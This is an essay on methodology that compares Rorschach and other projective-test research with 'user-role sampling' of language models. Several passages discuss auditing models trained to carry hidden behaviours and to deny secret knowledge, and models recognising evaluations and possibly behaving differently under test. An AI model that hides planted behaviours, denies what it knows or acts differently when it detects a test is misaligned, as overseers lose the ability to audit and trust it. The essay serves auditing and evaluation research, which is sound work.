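In 1999 Thomas Shaffer and two colleagues gave the Rorschach inkblot test to 123 adults in California who were not patients. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that about one in six scored in the pathological range on the Schizophrenia Index. And 29% gave at least one reflection response, such as an animal and its mirror image in water, compared with 7% in Exner's norms. Exner's system treats such responses as a rare sign of narcissism.

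The psychologist James Wood and three colleagues then pooled 32 other studies of non-patient adults and found the same pattern. Nine of the scores differed from Exner's norms by at least half a standard deviation, and the largest difference was 1.67 standard deviations, according to *Toward International Normative Reference Data for the Comprehensive System* (Meyer, Erdberg and Shaffer, 2007).

Bad norms also misled researchers. In a 1994 book, Carl Gacono and Reid Meloy compared prisoners who had antisocial personality disorder with Exner's norms, and concluded that the prisoners were narcissistic, anxious and prone to disordered thinking. Wood and colleagues point out that ordinary American adults show the same pattern when compared with those norms. Because Gacono and Meloy had no comparison group of their own, they couldn't tell whether a result reflected something unusual about the prisoners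 or an error in the norms.

Wood and Nezworski (2001) report in *Problems with the Norms of the Comprehensive System for the Rorschach* that several commentators accepted the criticism, but Exner and Gregory Meyer did not. Meyer (2001) argued in *Evidence to Correct Misperceptions About Rorschach Norms* that Exner had deliberately chosen people who were functioning well. None had a history of mental health treatment, and 94% came to the study through a job or a social organisation. The samples in the pooled analysis were more mixed, and at least five included current or former psychiatric patients.

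Meyer also found that the scoring rules had changed. Only about half the answers that Exner's 1974 tables listed as a good fit to the shape of the blot still counted as good in 1995. A new record could therefore look worse than an old one even if both people gave the same answers.

These arguments explain part of the gap, but they don't make the norms safe to use. A clinician who compares an ordinary adult with an unusually healthy group, and scores the adult by stricter rules, will still see too much illness. In Meyer's own figures, 2,125 people from nine countries scored on average about 0.4 standard deviations less healthy than Exner's non-patients across 69 scores, and about level with Exner's outpatients at the start of therapy. Meyer considers the 0.4 difference small, and natural for a broader population. But if the typical adult scores like someone starting therapy, such a score is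 no evidence that a person needs therapy.

The new scoring tables can't explain the reflection responses, because Meyer found no change in the scoring examples for those. Meyer later worked with Shaffer and Philip Erdberg on new norms from 4,704 records in 17 countries. In those norms, 25% of adults gave a reflection response, close to the Californian figure. Meyer and colleagues encourage clinicians to use the new norms for adults, but advise against drawing conclusions from many of the scores in children, because the samples of children differed too much from one another.

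### Three possible norms for a model

A researcher could compare the user turns a model writes with real users' replies, with user turns written by other models, or with user turns written by the same model before post-training. In a hypothetical example, a chat model writes the next user turn in many conversations where the assistant has refused a request, and 14% of these turns are hostile.

| Norm | Hostile turns in the same conversations | What the model's 14% suggests |
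|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | It underestimates hostility |
| Twenty other chat models | 6% on average | It writes unusually hostile users |
| The same network before post-training | 25% | Post-training made its users gentler |

All three verdicts are correct, and the first two fit together:

14 − 20 = (6 − 20) + (14 − 6).

The other models simulate users who are, on average, 14 points less hostile than real users. This model's simulated users are 8 points more hostile than that average, which leaves them 6 points below real users. A researcher who compared this model only with the others might conclude that it has a low opinion of people, when it actually predicts users' hostility more accurately.

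Real users' replies are closer to an answer key than to norms in the usual psychological sense. Psychologists compare a person who takes the Rorschach with other people who took it, so the equivalent norms for a model would come from other models that simulated users. When a model's simulated user departs from the real replies, the departure is an error in the model's forecast.

Real users' replies are an incomplete baseline for judging simulated users, because real users can leave without replying. Suppose 100 people receive a refusal, 60 leave, and 8 of the remaining 40 reply angrily. Then 20% of the replies are angry, but only 8% of the people sent an angry reply. Simulated users can't leave, so 20% is the right figure to compare them with, but it describes only the people who chose to continue.

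Other models are the best norm for finding out what is distinctive about one model, because they can take the test under identical conditions. But eight models from one developer may share so much training data that they add little more than a single model would. A norm could therefore give each developer equal weight, just as Meyer and colleagues weighted their 17 countries equally regardless of how many people each contributed.

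Such a norm would also go out of date quickly. Meyer notes that a level of ability that earned an IQ of 100 two generations ago would earn 64 to 82 on current norms, depending on the test. Developers replace their models every few months, so a norm based on last year's models may be of little use for judging a new one. Comparing even the newest models with one another also can't reveal an error they all share.

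**The network before post-training** shows what post-training changed, but it isn't a neutral picture of people. Naous and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's perplexity on real user messages was 98.3 before post-training and 26.2 after. On a second collection of messages, it was 90.0 before and 40.3 after. The chat version therefore predicted real users better, perhaps partly because it had been trained on the chat format. If a network writes ruder users before post-training than after it, the ruder users aren't necessarily more realistic.

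Whichever norm a researcher chooses, the same judge has to score both the simulated users and the norm, at the same temperature and the same point in the conversation. A new judge can change the rates as much as Exner's new tables did, as happened when one lowered gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Most comparisons with people use the instructed form of simulation. Naous and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with UserLM-8b, which they trained on the human side of real conversations. The figures in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

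| Who writes the user's side | Variety of first messages | Overlap with the stated goal | Ending the conversation | Keeping to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 94.0 | 1.7 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 81.3 | 24.0 | 3.5 | 78.1 |
| UserLM-8b | 94.6 | 2.7 | 63.5 | 94.7 |

Variety measures how little the wording of different first messages overlaps. The chat models wrote messages that were more alike than people's, and they copied more words from the description of the user's goal. They also hardly ever stopped. The score for ending the conversation is

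F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's endings that came where the real person had stopped, and R is the share of real endings that the model matched. GPT-4o scored 1.4 even though its instructions told it how to end the conversation.

For the last column, the simulated user asked a factual question, such as who sang a certain song, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and suggested another topic. The score is the share of 2,000 conversations in which the simulated user declined the suggestion and kept to the question. Naous and colleagues suspect that chat models accept the suggestion because post-training has made them too agreeable. But they had no human score for comparison, and some people would accept the change of topic, so UserLM-8b's 94.7 may be no more realistic than GPT-4o's 71.0.

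*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, all dealing with the same AI customer service agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its user turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to accuse the agent, while the simulators tended to redirect it politely, for instance by offering an email address instead.

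These habits made the agent's work easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators.

The norm in this study comes from paid crowd workers who played customers from a written role and had no flight or refund of their own at stake. Someone who has really lost a booking might be much angrier, or more polite in the hope of getting help. The researchers also counted polite and accusing language by matching words, which can mistake a sarcastic "thank you" for politeness.

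UserLM-8b did badly here, scoring 62.0 on a 0-to-100 index of overall similarity to people. GPT-4o scored 71.2, the best simulator scored 76.0, and different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. UserLM-8b expressed certainty in 10.6% of its turns, compared with 1.0% for people, and gave nearly twice as many details such as order numbers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results of such specialised models to trouble following a complex role. Evidently, a model that is realistic in open-ended chat can be unrealistic in customer service, so a single norm for "users" would be misleading.

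The index also conceals the direction of a difference, which a projective reading needs. For each habit, Zhou and colleagues compare the model's rate M with the human rate H by computing

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as a simulated user, which gives it a score of about 48. A simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of its turns would get the same score, although its behavior would suggest the opposite view of customers.

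*MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the variety of each simulator's vocabulary with that of real users in the same dataset, using a z-score that shows whether the simulator is above or below the human average. It covers 795 conversations from four datasets. In ClariQ, where people answer clarifying questions about a search, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 used a more varied vocabulary than people did. In QULAC, another set of clarifying exchanges, every general-purpose model used a less varied one, though the human messages there are so short that the measure is not very reliable. These opposite results are compatible with a fixed habit in the models, because a simulator that wrote the same way everywhere could still be above the human average in one dataset and below it in another.

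Hathidara and colleagues also had a judge model read a real and a simulated conversation and choose the user who sounded more human. A perfect imitation would win half the time. Claude Sonnet 4's users won about 65% of comparisons on ChatbotArena, a set of open-ended chats, with Claude Sonnet 4 itself as the judge. Since the real users were human, a win rate above half probably reflects the judge's idea of a person more than the quality of the imitation. GPT-4o's score for similarity to the real user also ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge. This is a good reason to use real replies as the norm instead of a judge's opinion of what sounds real.

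Their most important result for user-role sampling came from removing the description of the user's goal. Another model had written this description from the real conversation, and it also covered the user's tone and personality. Without it, similarity scores on ChatbotArena fell from 0.55 to 0.16 for GPT-4o and from 0.45 to 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 4, so much of the realism had come from the description. The simulated user turns used to read a model's dispositions are generated without such a description, so they need their own norms, and figures from instructed simulators can't replace those norms.

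### Customers who turn into sellers

Simulated users sometimes show echoing, in which an agent drops its own role and takes on its partner's. In Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues' *Echoing* (2025), one model played a customer and another a seller in more than 2,500 conversations, negotiating over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Each had private goals and tools. In one case, a customer's agent began to talk like hotel staff and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

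Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of sale. The rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (32.7%) and high reasoning effort (32.9%). Telling the agent that it represented only the customer reduced echoing but didn't eliminate it. Making agents reply in a structured format lowered the rate to 9%. Echoing usually appeared after seven or more turns, so norms from the start of a conversation don't apply to the end of one.

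Models playing customers lost their role more often than models playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may favour the business side of such conversations. If so, a model playing a customer is reverting to the service role it was trained on most. But the comparison isn't balanced, because 22 model configurations played customers and only three played sellers. A fairer comparison would have each model play both roles.

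Even a balanced comparison would not show whether the model is imitating its partner or returning to the assistant's role. When the partner is a seller, the two look the same because sellers also offer help. Pairing two customers, for example to decide which hotel to book, would distinguish the two explanations. A model imitating its partner would keep talking like a customer, while one returning to the assistant's role would start offering to help.

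### Do polite simulated users reflect expectations or manners?

If most models write users who are too polite, the models may share a mistaken prediction of how people behave, or the assistant's own politeness may be carrying over into the user's turns. Both explanations fit GPT-4o's figure of 49% polite turns.

The best evidence for carry-over is that the politeness comes with other marks of the assistant. Naous and colleagues ran first messages through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be human-written. Real messages averaged 90%, GPT-4o's averaged 3%, and those of the Llama chat models averaged less than 1%. The simulators were told to be brief and make occasional typos, but their messages still read as AI prose. As described earlier, GPT-4o also often answered its own question when the assistant asked it for the answer. A wrong belief about how polite people are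 wouldn't cause it to do this.

Post-training also seems to have effects that are hard to remove. User models that Naous and colleagues trained from chat versions of Llama predicted real messages less well than those trained from versions without post-training. The user model trained from the larger chat version did worse than the one trained from the smaller, with a perplexity of 27.3 compared with 18.5. If the chat versions had only lacked knowledge about users, training on the same real conversations should have closed the gap.

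The simulated users may instead be polite because of the training data. Developers often use synthetic conversations for post-training, and the user messages in them may be tidier and more courteous than real ones. A model trained on such messages could assign a high probability to polite users without any of the assistant's manner carrying over. This would also explain why models from different developers make the same mistake, if they train on similar synthetic data.

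Role confusion doesn't always come from assistant training. Zhou and colleagues report that UserLM-8b sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Naous and colleagues had built that model from a network without post-training, so it had no assistant persona to carry over. It may simply have generated the wrong side of the conversation.

Attempts to correct the model's forecast of customers directly have had unclear results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. If the model simply had a wrong idea of customers, the prompt should have helped more, but models can also overdo a long list of instructions.

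Carry-over is the more likely explanation for simulated users' style, such as their courtesy, tidy sentences and recognisably artificial tone. The evidence for carry-over is much weaker for what they do, such as forgiving an agent's mistake or trusting its answer, because a model could have learned these behaviours from unrealistic training conversations. Comparing models would help. If politeness carries over, the models with the most polite assistants should also write the most polite users, even after training on the same user messages. Zhou and colleagues kept the customer service agent fixed, so their experiment didn't measure how polite each simulator was as an assistant.

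The answer also affects comparisons between models. In the invented example, one model's users were hostile 8 points more often than other models' users. That model could expect more hostility from users. But if the other models' users are gentle only because the assistant's courtesy carries over to them, the difference could just mean that less courtesy carries over in this model.

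## How the examiner shapes the result

Norms are useful only if everyone took the test the same way. Suppose one researcher's norms come from conversations that end with a curt refusal, and another's from conversations that end with an apologetic one. A model whose simulated users are hostile 14% of the time could look unusual compared with one set of norms and ordinary compared with the other. Psychologists call this an examiner effect. Examiners can alter a result by how they give the test, what they expect the respondent to say, and how they interpret the answers.

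An examiner's manner and expectations can change the answers themselves, whereas interpretation changes only the conclusions drawn from them. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, call the first kind of bias interactional and the second noninteractional. Another judge can rescore old answers, but nobody can recover the answers that a different examiner would have obtained.

### How the test is given

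Saul Rosenzweig warned in 1933 that an experimenter's warmth, gestures, sex and race could influence people's responses. In Edith Lord's 1950 Rorschach study, three women gave the test to 36 men, acting neutrally on one occasion, warmly on another and coldly on a third. The men's answers changed with the examiner's manner, but they differed more from one examiner to another. In 1954, however, Berger found no significant examiner influence.

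In a 1960 review of the evidence on projective tests, Joseph Masling concluded that people draw on the instructions, their feelings about the examiner, and the examiner's unintended cues, as well as the inkblot or picture (quoted in Nozick, 1972, *Extraversion-Introversion and the Experimenter Bias Effect*). Rosnow and Rosenthal cite a clinical study in which patients' Rorschach responses depended partly on how much control the examiner had over their fate, though the examiner's status made little difference.

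Training changes how examiners give the Rorschach test. An Italian research team collected records from 212 ordinary adults, took further training, and then tested another 101. The team scored both sets reliably, but the later records were much richer and more complex. Some of that difference may come from the people tested, since the two samples didn't overlap.

It is hard to guess which features of a testing session will matter. Eleanor Sacks spent an hour a day for ten days with two groups of three-year-olds, acting as an interested teacher with one group and a dull teacher with the other. IQ scores then rose by 14.5 points in the first group and 5.0 in the second, compared with 1.6 among children she hadn't met, though the study had only 30 children in all. But when H. B. Hovey gave an intelligence test to 171 people, those who took it in a room with bells, buzzers, a circular saw and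 four students doing acrobatics scored as well as those in a quiet room.

In user-role sampling, the text before the user turn, especially the assistant's last message, plays the part of the examiner's manner. The researcher can influence the model only through this text, not through facial expression or tone of voice, so another researcher can give the test in exactly the same way. An examiner testing a person face to face can't do this.

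A context can bias the answer even if it is repeated exactly. As described earlier, GLM-4.7 wrote far more follow-ups when the assistant's answers were cut short. Smaller changes, such as an apology or a shorter sentence, could affect how hostile or trusting the simulated users are. In an invented example, model A's simulated users are hostile 20% of the time after a curt refusal and 8% after an apologetic one, while model B's are hostile 16% and 12% of the time. Both models average 14%. A researcher who used only the curt refusal would conclude that A predicts more hostility than B, and one who used only the apologetic refusal would conclude the opposite.

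Both researchers would miss the most interesting difference, which is that A's users respond more strongly to the assistant's manner. This could itself be a disposition, but a researcher would have to try several versions of the assistant's message to find it.

### Supplying the user's opening words

Researchers sometimes also write the beginning of the user turn and let the model finish it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, did this with models they had trained to know something and deny knowing it. In their example, the assistant refuses to reveal its secret but invites a guess. The researchers then write the start of a user reply that states the answer, so the model only has to complete the sentence.

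Supplying the first words was among the researchers' most effective methods for obtaining a secret word. The strong steering doesn't undermine that result, because the word is right or wrong however they obtain it. But steering does matter when estimating how often a model expects hostility, because supplying the first words changes the probability being estimated.

Write w for the supplied words and c for the rest of the context. For any user turn u that begins with w,

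P(u | c, w) = P(u | c) / P(w | c),

and every other turn now has a probability of zero. Suppose 14% of a model's user turns are hostile, and that half of the hostile turns begin with "No", compared with 5% of the others. "No" then opens 0.14 × 0.50 + 0.86 × 0.05, or 11.3%, of all turns. Of the turns that begin this way, 0.07 / 0.113, or about 62%, are hostile. A researcher who supplies "No" will find that 62% of the simulated users are hostile, although the model would have written hostile users only 14% of the time without help.

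The formula also lets the researcher compute P(w | c), the probability that the model would have written the supplied words itself, and report it beside the result as a check. In the example, 62% of 11.3% is 7%, the share of all user turns that begin with "No" and are hostile. If P(w | c) is one in a million, the model would almost never have produced the resulting user on its own. Such a user may still reveal what the network has learned, but it isn't evidence about how the model predicts people will usually behave.

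Opening words can also reduce unusable output, because a model that has to continue "Thanks, but" is less likely to copy the original question. A researcher who uses them this way should try several openings and check whether the models rank in the same order under each. With a single opening, the researcher can't tell whether a difference between two models holds for simulated users in general or only for those who begin with those words.

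### What the examiner expects

The best-known case of an examiner's expectation shaping an answer is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The German psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated him in 1904. According to Rosnow and Rosenthal, Hans became less accurate when Pfungst fitted him with blinders so that he couldn't see the questioner, moved the questioner further away, or used questioners who didn't know the answer. Hans had been responding to small movements, such as a questioner straightening up as the taps reached the right number. Most of the questioners didn't know they were giving a signal.

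Masling tested the same possibility with the Rorschach in 1965. He taught the test to 14 graduate students, telling half of them that experienced examiners get more answers about humans than about animals, and the other half the reverse. Each student then tested two people. The students' expectations significantly altered the answers they got. Masling looked for signs that the students had rewarded the answers they wanted, for example with an approving remark, but according to Nozick he found no such pattern. Marwit and Marcia found a similar effect in 1967 with Holtzman's inkblots.

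Rosenthal and Rubin (1978), in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, combined 345 experiments on expectations in eight areas, one of which was inkblot tests. Rosnow and Rosenthal report that 44% of the inkblot results were statistically significant in the predicted direction, at a level that chance alone would reach 5% of the time. The average effect was d = 0.84, where

d = (mean under one expectation − mean under the other) / standard deviation.

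If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.84 means the average person whose examiner expected high scores would outscore about 80% of those whose examiner expected low scores. The effects in reaction-time experiments (0.17) and laboratory interviews (0.14) were much smaller.

Unpublished failures could have inflated these averages. Rosenthal and Rubin calculated that it would take more than 65,000 unseen studies with null results to make the overall finding barely significant. That is good evidence that expectations sometimes have an effect, but it doesn't establish the effect's size, because including a few hundred missing studies could lower the average considerably without reducing it to zero.

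Some attempts to repeat the research also failed. In the standard experiment, students showed people ten photographs of faces and asked them to rate each person from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode had chosen photographs that averaged about zero, then told half the students to expect ratings of +5 and half to expect −5. The students who expected higher ratings got them. Nozick reports that T. X. Barber and colleagues repeated this experiment five times without finding the effect, and that Theodore Jacob also failed to find it.

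Masling suggested that the results varied because expectation matters mainly when a task is ambiguous. People who can't tell what the right answer is look to the examiner for help. He showed people groups of dots for different lengths of time, and the examiner's expectation had more influence when the dots appeared only briefly. Barko and Felton each later found the effect with an ambiguous task but not with a structured one. Projective tests depend on ambiguity to let the respondent's personality influence the answer, but the same ambiguity lets the examiner's expectation influence it too.

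An experimenter's expectations can influence participants even through a recording. In 1968 John Adair and Joyce Epstein had experimenters with different expectations record their instructions, then played the recordings to new participants. Their answers still moved towards what each experimenter had expected. The evidence is mixed, because Carlson and Hergenhahn didn't find the effect when people couldn't see the experimenter. But a fixed context for a language model is much like a recording. A researcher who expects a model to write hostile users may put harsher refusals in the context, and everyone who reuses that context will repeat the bias exactly.

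### Auditors who know what to look for

The risk is greater when an auditor writes new prompts as it goes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent could use several tools, including user-role sampling. In one version of the tool, a separate model wrote varied prompts, ran them on the model under investigation and returned the results. The agent could give this separate model a hint about what to explore.

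Hints make a search more efficient, and this version of the tool helped the agent more than the simple one did. But suppose the agent suspects that a model flatters people. It asks for prompts about flattery, and the prompt writer produces conversations in which the assistant praises the user's poem. The model then writes users who are delighted. Most models would do the same, so the delighted users alone aren't evidence that this model tends to flatter. To find out whether this model responds differently, the agent would have to run the same prompts on a model without the trait.

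The prompts also limit what an investigator can find. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent transcripts from a standard set of test scenarios, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But the number of runs in which it found a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

Early results can strengthen an expectation. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe an experiment in which the first few participants were accomplices, who gave half the student experimenters the results they had predicted and the other half the opposite. Those results affected how the experimenters behaved, which in turn affected the answers of the genuine participants who came next. An agent that writes each prompt after reading the last reply works in a similar loop. If an early user turn happens to sound hostile, the agent may write tenser conversations, which produce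 more hostile users.

Searching through many contexts can mislead an investigator even if every prompt is fair. Suppose a model's simulated users are hostile 10% of the time in each of 20 contexts, and the investigator samples 50 user turns from each. The standard error in one context is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 50), or about 4.2 percentage points. The highest of the 20 measured rates will be about 18% on average, by chance. An investigator who reports that context as the one that brings out the model's hostility will have mistaken chance variation for an effect of the context. New samples from the same context would reveal the mistake, because their rate would fall back to around 10%.

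A correct answer is also more impressive when the auditor starts with less information. In the study by Cywiński and colleagues, the auditor was another language model that had to guess the secret from the evidence. When the secret was the user's gender, the auditor was told this and chose between two options, so a random guess would have been right half the time. When the secret was a word, it had one guess and no list of options.

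In AuditBench, the agent knew it was looking for a planted behaviour and could finish with ten predictions. All 56 models had such a behaviour, so the agent's success rate can't show how often it would report one in a model without one. Someone who wants to know whether a new model has a hidden trait needs this false alarm rate as much as the success rate.

### Seeing signs that aren't there

Loren and Jean Chapman wanted to know why clinicians kept reporting test signs that research had failed to support. Their 1967 study concerned the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure. Many clinicians said that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes and that men who worried about their manliness drew broad shoulders. The Chapmans showed students 45 drawings, each with two problems that the person who drew it supposedly had. They paired the drawings and problems so that no feature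 of the drawings was associated with any problem. The students still reported the same connections as the clinicians.

The Chapmans called this illusory correlation and attributed it to associations between ideas. Suspicion brings eyes to mind, so a drawing with strange eyes and the label "suspicious" seems to fit and is easy to remember. To detect a real correlation, the students would have had to compare two proportions:

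difference = P(odd eyes | suspicious) − P(odd eyes | not suspicious).

If 10 of 20 suspicious patients and 10 of 20 other patients draw odd eyes, the two groups draw them at the same rate. Someone who mainly remembers the ten odd-eyed drawings by suspicious patients will still think they have seen ten pieces of evidence that suspicious people draw odd eyes.

The illusion persisted when students saw the drawings repeatedly and when the Chapmans offered a prize for accuracy. It weakened when the Chapmans made the expected feature appear less often with its supposed problem than without it, but many students still reported the connection.

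In 1969, when American psychiatry classed homosexuality as a disorder, the Chapmans studied the signs that clinicians used to identify homosexual men from the Rorschach. Earlier research had given some support to two signs, neither of which brings homosexuality to mind. The 32 clinicians seldom mentioned these, and preferred signs with an obvious association but no support, such as seeing women's clothing in a blot. Students who read invented responses made the same mistake, even when the Chapmans had written the responses so that the two supported signs did correlate with homosexuality. The students noticed the supported signs more readily once the Chapmans removed the obvious ones.

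It is easy to read too much into simulated user turns. Curt messages might look like evidence that the model thinks users are rude, spelling mistakes that they are stupid, and repeated questions that they don't listen. If a researcher already knows that a model's assistant is impatient, a few impatient users will seem to confirm that the trait carries over. To check, the researcher also has to count the impatient users simulated by models with patient assistants.

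Clinicians commonly try to avoid such mistakes by trusting a projective result only when it agrees with other information. Garb, Wood and colleagues argue in *Effective Use of Projective Techniques in Clinical Practice* that this doesn't work. When an invalid sign agrees with an interview, the agreement is a coincidence, but it still makes the clinician more confident. The same would happen to a researcher who accepted a reading of simulated users because it matched the model's reputation.

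### A judge model with a theory

A judge model may make similar mistakes, since it has also learned to associate some words with certain traits. Its instructions can also introduce a hypothesis. A judge told only to decide whether a user turn is hostile may rate it differently from one first told that the model being tested is suspected of expecting hostile users.

The possible size of the problem is easy to calculate. Let p be the true share of hostile turns, s the chance that the judge labels a hostile turn as hostile, and f the chance that it gives that label to a turn that isn't. The measured rate is

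s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p.

Suppose 5% of turns are hostile and the judge flags 90% of those. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other turns, the measured rate of hostility is 6.4%. If the theory makes the judge more likely to see hostility in ambiguous turns, so that it wrongly flags 10%, the measured rate is 14%, and most of the flagged turns aren't hostile. The effect is large because there are many more ordinary turns than hostile ones, and the judge can wrongly flag any of them.

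If the judge scores a second model's user turns under the same instructions and makes errors at the same rates, the measured difference between the models is (s − f) times the true difference. A high f no longer creates a difference where none exists, but it makes a real one look smaller. But if the judge is told the theory about only one of the models, two models with the same true rate of 5% would appear to differ by almost 8 percentage points.

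### Recognising a test

In his 1933 paper, Rosenzweig wrote that "everyone is a psychologist". People in an experiment wonder what the experimenter is trying to find out and what the experimenter thinks of them. Later psychologists disagreed about how this affects participants' behaviour. According to Nozick, Martin Orne thought people try to confirm the hypothesis because they want to help science, while Milton Rosenberg thought they mainly want to make a good impression.

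Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given a random evaluation and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In most evaluations, the concern is that a model will behave better than usual if it recognises the test. User-role sampling raises a different problem because the model writes the part of the person giving the test. If the model represents the conversation as an evaluation, a likely next user message is another test question or a comment on whether the assistant passed. That prediction would be accurate, since the user is in fact a researcher, but it would reveal little about how the model would predict ordinary users to behave.

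Test recognition could also create false differences between models. Suppose two models both expect 20% of ordinary users, and no testers, to be hostile after a refusal. In a rather artificial conversation, one model simulates a tester 30% of the time, which lowers its rate of hostile replies to 14%. The other recognises the test more often and simulates a tester 60% of the time, so its rate is 8%. The researcher would conclude that the models have different expectations of users, when they differ only in how readily they recognise a test.

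The copied benchmark questions and the Qwen models' exam questions, described earlier, could be signs of this, but training on single questions explains both at least as well. A simulated user who remarks on the purpose of the test would be much better evidence.

A researcher could measure the effect by taking real conversations and adding signs of a test one at a time, such as placeholder names, an unlikely coincidence or an invented company. A judge would then label each simulated user as a tester or an ordinary user, without knowing which version of the conversation it came from. At the extreme, the researcher could state in the system prompt that the conversation is an evaluation. If even that produced few testers, subtler signs would be unlikely to produce many.

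Even if none of the simulated users is visibly a tester, the model might have recognised the test and written an ordinary but unusually agreeable user. With an open-weight model, researchers could train a probe on the activations to distinguish tests from real use, then check whether the user turns become less hostile as the probe rates the conversation more test-like. They would need to match the conversations for subject and tone, since real users may be angrier than the people who write tests.

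### Reducing the examiner's influence

The simplest precaution is to fix the contexts before sampling and give the same ones to every model. The writer's expectations can still influence the contexts, so it helps to have several people write versions independently, including someone who expects the opposite result.

Any words that start a simulated user turn should be tested for neutrality, because even "Well," may invite a complaint. To get neutral photographs, Rosenthal and Fode chose ones that people had rated near zero. A researcher can similarly sample from a group of reference models with and without each opening, and keep the openings that barely change the rate of hostile turns. Leaving the user turn empty is better still if the models produce enough usable text.

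Control models show what the examiner's prompts produce without the trait. The original model is a weak control, since the extra training may have changed the simulated users in ways unrelated to the trait. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of their models on 3,000 conversations that showed the hidden behaviour and 3,000 general ones. A better control for these models would be trained on 6,000 general conversations. They also trained their models not to confess, so the control should receive comparable training. It also needs the same system prompt, which gives the model a fictional name and developer.

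Pfungst discovered that Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer, so the judge should be blinded. It should receive user turns from all the models in random order, without model names or any mention of the hypothesis. Deciding whether a turn is a reaction may require the preceding conversation, but hostility is often clear from the turn alone. Scoring hostility with and without the preceding conversation would show how much the context influences the judge.

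Removing the models' names may not blind the judge, because some models have a recognisable style. For instance, a turn that opens with private reasoning may identify gpt-oss. The researcher can check this by asking the judge to guess which model wrote each turn. If it guesses much better than chance, it isn't blind, and any difference between the models deserves more suspicion.

An auditor that writes its own prompts can't be blind to its own hypothesis, but a researcher can vary what the auditor is told about the model. Rosnow and Rosenthal call this an expectancy control design. Half the auditors investigate a model with the trait, and half investigate a control model. Within each half, the researcher tells some auditors that the trait is present and others that it is absent. The invented figures below are percentages of user turns that show the trait.

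| | Auditor told the trait is present | Auditor told the trait is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the trait | 24 | 16 |
| Control model | 14 | 6 |

The trait adds 10 points regardless of what the auditor believes, and the belief adds 8 points regardless of which model the auditor investigates. In an ordinary study, auditors would know which model had the trait, so the researcher would compare 24% with 6% and attribute all 18 points to the trait.

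Researchers should also write their coding rules before they see the data. GLM-4.7's request for an even shorter cover letter could count as hostile, impatient or simply clear feedback, and a researcher who hopes to find hostile users will be tempted to choose the first label. The rules should also cover which turns to discard, how many to sample and which comparison will decide the question. Researchers who have to read some output to write sensible rules should leave those conversations out of the final analysis. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly set aside 12 models for developing their tools.

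Written rules prevent a researcher from changing the definition of hostility to suit the results, but the definition can still be wrong. The clinicians in the Chapmans' studies could have written down in advance that odd eyes indicate suspicion, applied the rule blindly to every drawing and agreed perfectly on the scores. They would have discovered the mistake only by checking the scores against a separate measure of how suspicious the patients were.

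## Tests on models with planted traits

Checking a score against a separate measure tests its validity, which is the degree to which the score supports a particular inference. A test can support one inference and not another. For example, Lilienfeld and colleagues note that when someone is asked to draw a person, some scores based on the drawing may be moderately good signs of artistic ability or intelligence but useless as signs of mental illness. Similarly, user-role sampling might show what a model has memorised without showing how its assistant will behave, so each use needs its own evidence.

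### How the projective tests did

Lilienfeld and colleagues call a score empirically supported only if it meets three conditions. It must relate consistently to a specific outcome, such as a symptom, a trait or a kind of behaviour. Several rigorous studies must have found that relation. Those studies must come from independent research groups, because a single laboratory can repeat the same mistake.

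Research on children's drawings shows why independent groups matter. In 1994 Drachnik reviewed 15 years of clients' drawings and found that 14 of the 43 children identified as sexually abused had drawn protruding tongues, compared with only 2 of the 194 other clients, a very large difference (d = 1.44). Two other researchers, in 1987 and 1996, compared abused children with other children at mental health clinics and found differences of only d = 0.09 and d = 0.08.

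The Rorschach scores that met the conditions mostly concern disordered thinking. People with schizophrenia or borderline personality disorder give more answers that are strangely worded or poorly match the shape of the blot. Scales for dependency and for predicting how well treatment will work also met the conditions. So did two scoring schemes for the Thematic Apperception Test, one for the need for achievement and one for how people portray relationships. The second helps identify borderline personality disorder, and one of its scales helps identify a history of sexual abuse.

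Most other scores failed, including many that clinicians used routinely. For example, independent researchers usually found no significant relation between John Exner's Depression Index and depression, although Exner wrote that the index correlated very highly with diagnoses of serious emotional problems.

Even scores supported by evidence can be weak predictors. Across published Rorschach studies, the average correlation between scores and outcomes was about .30, meaning the scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in outcomes. Achievement scores from the Thematic Apperception Test correlated .22 on average with outcomes such as income and success at work.

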